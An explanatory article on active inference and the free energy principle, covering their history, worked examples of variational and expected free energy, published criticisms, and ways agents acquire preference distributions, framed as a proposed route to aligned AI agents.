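# Active inference and the free energy principle as a route to aligned AI agents

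## What are the free energy principle and active inference?

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act, and a method for building artificial agents. It treats all three activities as probabilistic inference under a single model of the world. The theory grew out of the free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston put forward in the mid-2000s. According to this principle, one can describe any system that persists, such as a cell or an animal, as keeping the surprise of its sensory states low. "Surprise" here is a technical term for how improbable those states are. Some researchers now propose active inference as a safer foundation for AI than deep learning driven by rewards.

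*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that autonomous systems "act in accordance with human intent". Reinforcement learning, a common way to train an agent towards a goal, relies on a reward function, which gives each state or outcome a number. The agent learns to maximize the total. An active inference agent has no separate reward function. Its goals are part of its model of the world, which assigns high probabilities to the outcomes it is meant to bring about and low probabilities to the others.

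### How the idea developed

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that perception is unconscious inference, in which the brain works out what probably caused the incomplete evidence from the senses. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea through predictive coding, the hypothesis that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the errors, to the broader "Bayesian brain" hypothesis. The mathematics came from machine learning. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) describes how Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators realised that approximate inference amounts to optimising a quantity with the same form as Helmholtz's free energy, which in physics measures the energy available for work. The free energy in Friston's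 principle is a quantity of information, not physical energy.

Friston extended the use of free energy from perception to action. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, argued that a system can lower its free energy by changing the beliefs it encodes (perception) or by changing how it samples its surroundings (action). Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, applied this idea to build an agent that solved the mountain-car problem without any notion of reward, value or utility. In this standard exercise, an underpowered car must back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. In the usual version, described in *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (2020), the agent receives reward only when the car reaches the top. In 2010 Friston argued that several leading theories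 of the brain describe the optimisation of free energy, which would make the principle a candidate for a unified brain theory.

The early models ran in continuous time. During the 2010s researchers turned to agents that act in discrete time steps and have a finite list of states, observations and actions, which suits decision tasks better. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) defines one such agent. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) collects the mathematics in one place and lists earlier simulations of reading, addictive choice, visual neglect and playing the video game Doom.

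*Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022), the first comprehensive textbook, offers a "low road" to the theory, which starts from the brain as an inference machine, and a "high road", which starts from the question of how living things persist. Newcomers had needed a textbook. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, told Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that many of the original papers are "sort of horrible" in their presentation.

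### Surprise, free energy and belief

An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and produce the agent's observations. A state is hidden if the agent cannot observe it directly. For example, if the agent has a temperature sensor, the reading is an observation and the actual temperature of the heat source is a hidden state. The model assigns a joint probability p(o, s) to every combination of an observation o and a hidden state s. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution over hidden states and does not imply conviction or awareness.

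Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln p(o). An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of zero, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6. Surprise always depends on the model. Lundh (2026), in *Book review*, quotes the textbook's example of a fish, which has to stay in water to survive. Dry land is very surprising under a model that describes the life of a fish, but not under one that describes a cat.

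With a large model an agent cannot compute its surprise, because p(o) is a sum over everything that might have produced the observation. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, illustrates the difficulty with a small model that has 80 unknown parameters, each with ten possible values. The sum then has 10⁸⁰ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. The agent works instead with variational free energy, a computable upper bound on surprise. It takes a provisional belief q(s) about the hidden state and calculates

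F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − E_q[ ln p(o | s) ]

The first term, complexity, is the KL divergence of the belief q(s) from the prior p(s), which is the belief the agent held before the observation. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The second term, accuracy, is the logarithm of the probability of the actual observation in each hidden state, averaged over the states according to q(s). Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so an agent lowers it by finding a belief that accounts for the observation while departing as little as possible from the prior. F also equals the surprise plus the KL divergence between q(s) and the exact Bayesian answer, p(s | o). Because a KL divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprise.

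De Vries's text includes a medical case with only two hidden states, ill and healthy, that is small enough to work through. One person in a hundred has the disease. A test comes back positive for 95 per cent of ill people and for 15 per cent of healthy ones. A patient tests positive. Bayes' rule puts the probability of illness at 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.1485), or about 6 per cent. The free energy formula, applied to three possible beliefs, points to the same answer:

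| Belief that the patient is ill | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the prior, unchanged) | 0.00 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 6% (the Bayesian answer) | 0.06 | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| 95% (the test taken at face value) | 4.18 | 0.14 | 4.32 |

The belief of 95 per cent fits the positive result best, but it is very far from the prior. Free energy is lowest at 6 per cent, where it equals the surprise of a positive test, −ln 0.158, or 1.85. An agent that minimises free energy finds this belief by adjusting q until F stops falling, without summing over all the possibilities. In larger models it also restricts q to a simple family of distributions, so its answer is usually approximate.

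Once the positive result is in, no change of belief can bring free energy below 1.85. A different observation could, since a negative result would have had a surprise of only 0.17. An agent can therefore also lower free energy by acting to change what it observes. Kulveit gives the example of a person who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea but finds their hand empty. They can drop the prediction, or they can make it true by picking up the cup. For a person to act instead of dropping the prediction, some predictions have to resist revision. Kulveit says evolution has fixed our expectation of body temperature, so a person who gets cold puts on a sweater instead of just learning to expect being cold.

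### Markov blankets and the principle

The free energy principle extends this picture from agents with an explicit model to anything that persists over time. It defines the boundary of a system as its Markov blanket, the set of variables that separates the system statistically from its surroundings. Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside of the system provides no further information about the outside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects the surroundings. For a bacillus, Da Costa and colleagues in 2020 identified the cell membrane as the sensory states and the actin filaments inside the cell as the active ones. In models of people, the blanket usually surrounds the brain, so even a person's own arm counts as part of the outside world.

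De Vries sets out the derivation from three assumptions. First, the system and its surroundings follow a law of motion with random noise. Second, the system is in a non-equilibrium steady state, meaning it stays within a restricted range of states for a long time. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that an organism needs a constant influx of energy to do so. Third, the system has a Markov blanket. Under these assumptions, the system's internal and active states tend to drift down the gradient of surprise, towards more probable configurations.

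Describing the drift as inference takes the further step of interpreting the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside world. Under that interpretation, the drift amounts to minimising variational free energy. De Vries says that the dynamics do not require this interpretation, and much of the dispute over the principle is about how much the interpretation explains.

### The standard agent

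Most discrete active inference agents share one design, a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process the world is always in one of several states, and the next state depends only on the current state and on what the agent does. The agent never sees the state itself, only observations that give some evidence about it. Reinforcement learning uses the same structure with a reward added. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, leave the reward out of their definition because a preference distribution normally does its job. Four sets of numbers specify the agent:

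- A holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B holds the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action.
- C is the preference distribution, the probabilities that encode which outcomes or states the agent is to bring about. Many authors call it the prior preferences or the C vector.
- D holds the agent's initial beliefs about which state the world is in.

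In the medical case, the test's figures of 95 and 15 per cent belong to A, and the 1 per cent prevalence is D. A program can diagnose with A and D alone. An engineer would make it an agent that treats patients by adding a B, such as the chance that a given drug makes an ill patient healthy, and a C that puts most of its probability on the patient being healthy.

*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which uses active inference to model visual decisions, describes how the parts work together. The agent starts with the beliefs in D and considers several policies, or sequences of actions. For each policy, it uses B to predict the resulting states and A to predict the observations those states would produce. It then scores the predicted observations against C to get the policy's expected free energy, where lower is better. The agent acts, receives a new observation, updates its beliefs by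 lowering variational free energy, and repeats the cycle.

Over a longer period it can also learn A and B from experience, though these remain estimates. Torresan and colleagues distinguish the generative model inside the agent from the generative process, which is how the environment actually works. The two can differ a good deal, especially early on. Da Costa and colleagues noted in 2020 that an agent may even represent hidden states that do not exist in the external world.

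### Three claims that share a name

Kenny observes that people usually conflate active inference with the free energy principle, and cites the textbook's title as an example. Distinguishing three claims helps when making a judgement about AI.

The free energy principle itself is a mathematical claim about all systems that persist. Friston describes *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) as an attempt at "a theory of every 'thing'" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. According to *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), anything that reaches a non-equilibrium steady state counts as performing "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". One tests this claim by checking the derivation behind it and asking which real systems meet its assumptions.

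As a theory of the brain, active inference is an empirical hypothesis about what neurons compute. Da Costa and colleagues called it a "process theory" in 2020 and explicitly distinguished it from the free energy principle. The evidence for it consists of simulations that match recorded brain activity, such as the characteristic response to an unexpected stimulus in a regular series. More recently, *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) simulates neural activity with a hierarchical active inference model. Kulveit's impression is that neuroscientists now largely accept that brains predict their sensory input, while the idea that the same equations also guide action has both strong proponents and sceptics.

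*A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* (2017) presents active inference as an engineering recipe in which one specifies a generative model and then lets the agent process its observations only by minimising free energy. The specification starts with the genome in an animal, but an engineer writes it for a machine, so the engineer's priors define the steady state that the agent works towards. One judges the recipe by building agents and observing how well they perform and what they do.

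Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Kenny derives a discrete active inference agent from a single KL divergence, using standard methods and without using the free energy principle, so a flaw in the principle would not necessarily damage the recipe. Neither a proof that every bacterium minimises free energy nor recordings from the frontal cortex would show that a warehouse robot built on the recipe works better than one trained by reinforcement learning, or that its owner gave it sensible goals. De Vries uses the principle to argue for the recipe, and states that the paper contains no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

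### The safety claims

The case for active inference as a route to alignment concerns the engineering recipe. Most of it appears in the 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues or in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on alignment. Proponents make five main claims:

- Explicit goals: the agent's goals are written down as probabilities in its model, where people can inspect and change them.
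- Caution: the agent avoids outcomes that its preferences make improbable, and gathers information when it is unsure.
- Goals that can be satisfied: the agent can match a preference distribution and be done, whereas a total of rewards can keep growing.
- Readable models: the agent's beliefs refer to named states and causes, which people can interpret more easily than the weights of a neural network.
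- Shared understanding with people: the agent can infer a person's own model of the world, including what that person prefers, and act on it.

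## How does an active inference agent choose its actions?

An active inference agent ranks its policies by their expected free energy, usually written G. This quantity reflects how well a policy's predicted outcomes match the preference distribution and how much the agent expects to learn. Much of the argument that these agents are cautious depends on this formula.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "tidy up the report", which could mean "correct the spelling" (reading A) or "shorten the text" (reading B). The assistant can guess, say by acting on reading A. It can also ask the user which reading they meant, or wait.

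### One decision, step by step

1. The agent infers the present state. The hidden state here is what the user meant, and the assistant gives each reading a probability of 50 per cent.
2. The agent predicts the outcomes of each policy. If the assistant guesses, it predicts success with a probability of 50 per cent and failure with the same probability.
3. The agent calculates G for each future time step and adds up the results as far as its planning horizon. The assistant looks only one step ahead.
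4. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of −G for each policy and divides by the total, so a policy whose G is lower by 1 comes out about 2.7 times as probable.
5. The agent acts, and the cycle starts again.

Designs differ in the last two steps. Torresan and colleagues subtract the policy's variational free energy from −G before applying the softmax. This quantity is low if that sequence of actions would explain the observations so far. For each action, their agent then adds up the probabilities of all the policies that include it at that moment, and takes the action with the highest total. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), the agent selects a policy according to the softmax probabilities.

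### Two forms of the same score

The first way to write G is as risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) + E_q(s | π)[ H( p(o | s) ) ]

Here π is a policy, q(o | π) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe under that policy, and C(o) is the probability of outcome o under the preference distribution. Risk, the first term, is the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Ambiguity, the second term, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

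The second form is minus the expected log preference, minus the information gain:

G(π) = − E_q(o | π)[ ln C(o) ] − E_q(o | π)[ KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ]

The first part is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The second part compares the agent's belief about the hidden state before and after each possible observation. Because this part is subtracted, a policy scores better when the agent expects its belief to change more.

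The two forms are equal. The risk in the first form splits into minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes and minus the expected log preference. Adding the ambiguity gives

G(π) = − E_q(o | π)[ ln C(o) ] − ( H(o) − H(o | s) )

The bracket holds the total uncertainty about the next observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. This difference is the information gain, the amount that the observation is expected to reveal about the state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that the first form also contains the information gain, but splits it between the risk and the ambiguity.

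An agent that is still learning its model also has a novelty term. Da Costa and colleagues subtract the expected information gain about A, the probabilities that link states to observations. Torresan and colleagues do the same for B, which describes how actions change states. The assistant already knows both, so its novelty term is zero.

### The assistant's choice

Suppose the designer gives the assistant these preferences: success 0.50, failure 0.05, the answer "A" 0.15, the answer "B" 0.15, and silence 0.15. The risk of guessing is then 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.50) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.05), or 1.151. Ambiguity is zero for all three policies because each policy's outcome is certain once the user's meaning is known.

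| Policy | Predicted outcomes | Risk | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | success 50%, failure 50% | 1.151 | 1.844 | 0.693 | 1.151 |
| Ask | answer "A" 50%, answer "B" 50% | 1.204 | 1.897 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Wait | silence 100% | 1.897 | 1.897 | 0.000 | 1.897 |

Guessing has the lowest score, so an assistant that takes the most probable policy will guess. If it instead samples its policy from the softmax probabilities, it will guess 41 per cent of the time, ask 39 per cent and wait 20 per cent.

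Now the designer lowers the preference for failure to 0.01 and raises the preference for success to 0.54. Guessing then scores 1.918, worse even than waiting. The other two scores stay the same, so the assistant asks. A smaller change would have been enough. If the preferred probabilities of success and failure still total 0.55, the assistant switches from guessing to asking once the one for failure falls below about 0.045.

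This switch happens because a number the designer wrote makes the assistant cautious about guessing. Information gain does not cause it, since guessing and asking both yield 0.693. A failed guess reveals what the user meant just as surely as an answer does. Information gain explains only why asking beats waiting, since those two policies have the same expected log preference.

The assistant becomes less cautious as it becomes more certain. Suppose the assistant with the stricter preferences is 90 per cent sure of reading A. Guessing then scores 0.690 and asking scores 1.572, so it guesses. Unreliable answers also make asking less attractive. If the readings are equally likely but the user gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking has an ambiguity of 0.500 and its score rises to 1.704. The second form gives the same total, because the information gain drops to 0.193.

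### Does the score follow from the free energy principle?

Proponents have often presented G as a consequence of the free energy principle. They argue, roughly, that an agent must keep its free energy low, so it must expect its future actions to do the same. Otherwise it would choose policies that raised its free energy, and it would not be the kind of agent the principle describes. Because the future is uncertain, the agent has to minimise the free energy it expects.

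Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, examined this argument and found that the quantity it leads to is not G. They set two conditions for a free energy of the future, both of which ordinary variational free energy meets. It should be a divergence between the agent's belief about hidden states, given an observation, and its generative model. It should also be an upper bound on surprise. Extending the ordinary formula into the future gives a quantity that meets both conditions, which they call the free energy of the future. It looks very similar to G:

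Free energy of the future = E[ ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

Expected free energy (G) = E[ ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

In both lines, p̃ is a version of the generative model that includes the agent's preferences. The first line uses the agent's belief after the observation, and the second uses its belief before. The two lines differ by the information gain, so G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain.

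The free energy of the future penalises information gain because it carries over the penalty that the complexity term in perception places on beliefs that move far from the prior. An agent that minimised this quantity would therefore explore as little as possible. In the assistant's case, adding the information gain back to G gives 1.844 for guessing and 1.897 for both asking and waiting, so asking no longer has any advantage over waiting. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term in G is there "by construction", though they do not dispute that it is useful.

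They also propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future. It starts from the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers, and it keeps the information gain. But it equals G minus the ambiguity, so it removes the safeguard against unreliable answers. With the user who answers wrongly one time in five, asking would again score 1.204, the same as if the answers were always right.

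Researchers have largely accepted the criticism. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) still describes G as approximately the free energy at a future time step, but notes that this is technically not quite correct. Champion, Bowman and colleagues write in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the two free energies are now recognised as very different.

Another defence, which *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) states, is that G arises naturally in mathematical treatments of systems that organise themselves at a non-equilibrium steady state. Millidge and colleagues reply that such derivations start from another free energy, whose use as an objective needs its own justification. Champion and colleagues discuss a later version that Friston and others published in 2023. It connects the two free energies for systems with almost no random fluctuations,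 which sense their surroundings almost perfectly. Ambiguity is close to zero in such systems, but Friston and his co-authors keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. An assistant that sensed its surroundings this well would observe directly what the user meant and have nothing to ask, so the derivation leaves out the cases in which gathering information matters most.

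### Four formulations and a limit on preferences

Risk can compare either predicted observations or predicted hidden states with the preferred ones. Champion and colleagues count four formulations of G in the literature:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity, the first form above;
- information gain and expected log preference, the second form above;
- risk over states plus ambiguity;
- entropy and expected energy, which favours policies that keep many states within reach while leading to preferred states with predictable observations.

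They use the term "unification problem" for deriving all four formulations from a single definition. The first two formulations are equal, and so are the last two. The last two can be higher than the first two but never lower.

Neither pair is a fully satisfactory starting point. The textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives risk over states plus ambiguity from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states. But that definition cannot yield the first two formulations, which are only lower bounds on it. The definition based on risk over observations yields all four, but according to Champion and colleagues, nobody has yet justified it from first principles.

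The link between the two pairs also assumes that the preferred observations are those that A, the agent's own model of how states produce observations, predicts from the preferred states. This restricts what a designer can ask for. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, in which each state produces its matching observation 60 per cent of the time. If the designer wants the first observation 80 per cent of the time, working backwards gives the preferred states impossible probabilities of 2 and −1. Even an agent that was always in the best state would see the first observation only 60 per cent of the time, so any preference above 60 per cent or below 40 per cent conflicts with the model.

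An agent with preferences only over observations would still run with the 80 per cent target, and Champion and colleagues stress that working implementations exist. But the agent could never match its preferences, and its risk would never fall below 0.105. The assistant avoids this problem because each of its outcomes is certain in some state.

Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in this respect, because they are always valid. But these preferences are hard to specify in deep active inference, where a neural network learns the states and a person may not be able to tell what they represent. Designers may have to specify preferences over observations instead.

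### Deriving planning from ordinary inference

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology instead looked for a generative model whose ordinary variational free energy would already contain G. Their first paper on this, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025), adds the preference distribution and three "epistemic priors" to the model. One prior favours policies that keep many future states open, another favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model amounts to minimising the average G of the policies plus a complexity term that penalises changes in beliefs. The paper is theoretical and includes no simulations.

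Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) refined and tested the theorem in a later paper with the same title, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They say they constructed the epistemic priors to make G appear, not to express intuitive preferences. The priors also depend on the belief the agent is trying to calculate, which is unusual because a prior normally comes first. The agent therefore has to search for a belief consistent with the priors that belief generates, and in their tests this search converged reliably.

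The theorem shows that an agent can plan and perceive by minimising the same kind of quantity. It does not overturn the finding of Millidge and colleagues, because the designer still has to supply the drive to seek information, now through the model rather than the objective.

Epistemic priors helped the agent in one experiment but not in another. In a T-maze, a reward lies in one of two arms, and a cue in a side location reveals which. Across 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue, and they found the reward 48 and 52 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. In a larger task, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time with or without the priors, because it came across the key and the door while moving around.

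A second maze exposed a weakness in the standard way of calculating G, which scores each policy as a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose the assistant, with its original preferences, considers the sequence "ask, then act on reading A". The second step still has a 50 per cent chance of failure and scores 1.151. If it could consider the rule "ask, then do what the user says", the second step would be certain to succeed and score 0.693. An agent that scores only fixed sequences undervalues asking questions because it cannot account for its later use of the answer.

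In this maze an agent's moves could fail at random, and a cue again revealed the right goal. The agent that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in 66 per cent of runs and reached the right goal in 61 per cent. Nuijten and colleagues' agent, which in effect learns a rule for reacting to each state, succeeded in every run. An agent using the method from *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), which works out what the agent would believe after each possible observation, succeeded in 94 per cent.

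Later work from Eindhoven clarifies what each part of the mathematics does. In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) rewrote the epistemic priors as corrections to the ordinary variational free energy, each of which adds or subtracts an entropy. Other kinds of planning use the same baseline with different corrections. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) showed that the epistemic corrections are not enough to produce proper planning. Plain inference towards a goal tends to be too optimistic because it treats chance events as if they will turn out however the goal requires. To avoid relying on luck, the agent needs a separate planning correction, which Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues published in 2024.

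They tested the corrections on RockSample, a standard task in which an agent can check rocks from a distance before deciding which to collect. Checking a rock only provides information about it. The agent with all the corrections retrieved 98.7 per cent of the good rocks and earned an average reward of 4.01. Every other version walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1.00. One of these used the group's earlier method from *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025), which includes some epistemic priors but not the one for novelty. An agent can therefore have some epistemic priors and still not check any rocks.

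The full method has no proof of convergence, and the researchers have to tune one of its settings by hand for each environment. The approximations that make inference tractable can also remove the agent's reason to explore. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to agents that learn their model's parameters, but this works only if the approximate belief tracks how certain variables depend on each other. If the approximation treats them as independent, the information gain is zero for every policy.

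## Where do a working agent's goals come from?

The formula for expected free energy takes the preference distribution as given. Torresan and colleagues note that designers generally have to specify preferences in advance, because most active inference agents cannot learn what they should do. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by taking preferences from an environment's reward, from experts or from the agent's own history. A review of the field, *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), calls the problem of defining preferences "still unresolved for many practical applications".

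### Goals written by hand

The most direct way to give an agent goals is to assign a number to each outcome. In *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* (2019), Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston built an agent that crosses a frozen lake of nine squares. One square holds a Frisbee, which is the goal, and another is a hole. The agent knows the two locations but not which one holds the Frisbee. It observes its position and a score, which can be positive, neutral or negative.

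The researchers gave the positive score a value of 4 and the negative score a value of −4. These values are logarithms of relative probabilities, so the agent expects a positive score about 3,000 (e⁸) times as often as a negative one. If the neutral score's value is 0, a softmax function turns the three values into probabilities of 98.2 per cent for positive, 1.8 per cent for neutral and 0.03 per cent for negative. Only the differences between the values matter, so adding 10 to all of them would not change the probabilities.

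Engineers still use this method. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) applies it to two mechanical structures. The preferences favour bending a beam in the first structure, and low vibration and particular stiffnesses of a column and a beam in the second. The relative sizes of the numbers determine how strongly each preference influences the agent's actions, so the designer has to decide how much vibration a change in stiffness is worth.

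The effect of a hand-written preference also depends on the rest of the model. In one test on the frozen lake, the agent had no preferences and reached the Frisbee 44 per cent of the time. In another, it had an aversion to the hole but no preference for the Frisbee, and it never reached the Frisbee. Either of two squares could contain the hole, so the agent avoided both and moved around until its 15 steps ran out.

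### Goals copied from a reward

Many environments built for reinforcement learning supply a reward. A designer can treat this reward as an observation and have the agent prefer its highest value. According to Torresan and colleagues, this is common in larger applications of active inference. AXIOM, a recent game-playing agent, also takes its goals from the game's reward.

The method saves work, but it moves the goal out of the preference distribution. Someone who inspects the distribution learns only that the agent prefers high scores, and has to read the environment's code to find out what earns them. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* adds that rewards do not occur naturally and that the method works well only in carefully engineered environments.

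The designer also has to choose a scale for converting rewards into preferences, and there is no standard one. One common rule applies the softmax function to the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 then become preferences of 73 and 27 per cent, while rewards of 10 and 0 become 99.995 and 0.005 per cent. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston used values of 4 and −4 in their main experiments, but in another test they converted a reward of −100 into −ln 5, or about −1.6.

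### Goals learned from an expert

A single preference distribution can mislead an agent even when its goal is simple. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, give the mountain-car problem as an example. Designers often use a bell curve centred on the goal position, which makes positions near the goal more probable than distant ones. But the car has to back away from the goal before it can reach it, and this preference discourages it from doing so.

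Shin and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert. The network learned to predict what the expert would observe next. The agent used this prediction as its preference, so the preference changes with the situation. At the bottom of the valley, for instance, the agent can prefer to be higher up the opposite slope.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, on balancing a pole on a cart and on swinging up a jointed arm. They report that an agent with a hand-coded goal learned little on the mountain car and learned more slowly with the pole, but this comparison is hard to check because their table and discussion number the experimental settings differently. For the arm, they could not define a hand-coded goal clearly enough to run the test. Simply imitating the expert's actions worked about as well as their method on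 the mountain car and better with the pole. They acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple environments and that learning was unstable.

The experts in this study were trained reinforcement learning agents from a public collection. Their behaviour came from the environments' rewards, so the learned preferences also came indirectly from those rewards. An agent that learns this way also picks up the expert's habits. If the expert always takes a detour, the network will predict the detour, and nothing in the observations shows that it is unnecessary.

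A more recent robot agent learns from both demonstrations and its own successes. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, gave their agent only five demonstrations in each environment. One part of the agent's model predicts what will happen, and another predicts the states the agent would pass through on a successful run. The second part learns only from runs labeled as successful, whether an expert or the agent produced them.

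The agent then compares the reward it expects from its own plan with the reward it expects on the preferred path. The shortfall is the "preference regret", which the agent subtracts from the plan's expected reward:

score = r(plan) − [ r(preferred path) − r(plan) ] + a small bonus for uncertainty

If the plan's expected reward is higher than the preferred path's, the bracketed term is negative and the score goes up. Nguyen and colleagues designed it this way so that poor demonstrations would not limit the agent. As a result, the task's reward overrides the learned preferences whenever the two conflict.

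The agent succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on 23 of 32 simulated tasks, such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. Its lowest success rate was 8 per cent, on inserting a peg. The demonstrations made learning easier, but people still had to supply the reward and a definition of success.

### Goals learned from the agent's own past

Other agents learn preferences with no reward and no expert, by counting what they observe. The agent starts with the same small count for every outcome and adds to an outcome's count each time it occurs. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total:

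C(outcome) = count of the outcome / total of all counts

This is a standard way to estimate how often something happens. An agent that uses the estimate as its preference distribution will aim for outcomes that were frequent in the past.

Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston tried this on the frozen lake. An agent that falls into the hole stays there, so it keeps observing the hole and the count rises. In some runs the agent happened to find the hole first and learned to prefer holes, while in others it kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. When the agent was also learning how its environment worked, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

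The same thing could happen to the assistant described earlier, which can guess, ask or wait. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each of its five outcomes, then guesses 100 times without knowing what the user means and is right 50 times. Success and failure now each have a count of 51 out of 105, or a preferred probability of 49 per cent. The other three outcomes have about 1 per cent each.

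Guessing blindly now has a risk of only 0.03, because its predicted outcomes almost exactly match the preferences. Asking has a risk of 3.96, so the assistant will keep guessing. Even when the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the user means reading A, acting on A and acting on B both have a risk of 0.40. It has no reason to choose A, because it has learned to prefer failure as much as success.

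The rule counts how often outcomes occurred, regardless of whether they were good. An agent with a history of mistakes therefore learns to prefer the results of those mistakes. This preference makes the same outcomes more likely, which raises their counts further. Someone who controls what the agent encounters early on can influence its goals without editing the preference distribution.

Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston defend the method by arguing that an agent learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve. They count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and maintains it over time, so an agent that always hides in a hole is successful. They accept that such "ulterior motives" are clearly undesirable if the agent is supposed to solve a problem that someone has set, which is the case whenever someone deploys an AI system for a purpose.

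In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the counting rule to deep active inference with a method called Pepper. They trained a neural network to model the environment, then froze it so that any later change in behaviour came from the preferences alone. The agent updated its counts after each episode.

On a larger frozen lake that never changed, agents that learned preferences over hidden states settled in a small area and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. The agents explored widely when the researchers rearranged the lake every 20 steps, but when it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences and headed for one of two favoured locations. Agents that learned preferences over tile types were biased towards neutral tiles, which covered most of the map.

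In a three-dimensional room, the agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls. Those that started next to a wall stayed where they were. Nobody had chosen grey walls as a goal, but they were a common sight that the model could predict well.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward, a designer loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They consider Pepper unsuitable wherever people need to control an agent's behaviour, such as in autonomous vehicles. If someone did use it there, they write, people would have to supervise the agent while it established precise preferences.

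### Goals discovered along with the model

A more ambitious method has the agent build its whole model from experience, including its goal states. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, describe a procedure that learns a model "from, and only from, observations or data". They tested it on a small arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at rows of targets while bombs fall. The procedure has three phases:

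1. The agent watches 10,000 frames of random play and works out which parts of the screen change together.
2. It sees short games that include at least one reward. It keeps a state only if a path of 32 moves or fewer connects it to a goal state, and it removes moves that lead to costly states. It repeats this until it has found 64 goal states that it can reach from one another, which took about 170 games.
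3. It starts to play. At each step it works backwards from its goal states to find the shortest path to one of them, and it keeps adding useful states to its model.

In the third phase, the agent earned the maximum of 11 rewards in each of 50 games and never incurred a loss.

The agent found the goal states itself, but it did not decide what counted as a goal. Of the 111 streams of observations it received, 108 showed the pixels on the screen, one gave the paddle's position, and two signalled reward and punishment. A goal state is by definition one that produces at least one reward. The game's designers decided that only the central targets earned a reward, and that missing the ball or being hit by a bomb counted as a loss. In their conclusion, Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some observations are rewarding and others punishing.

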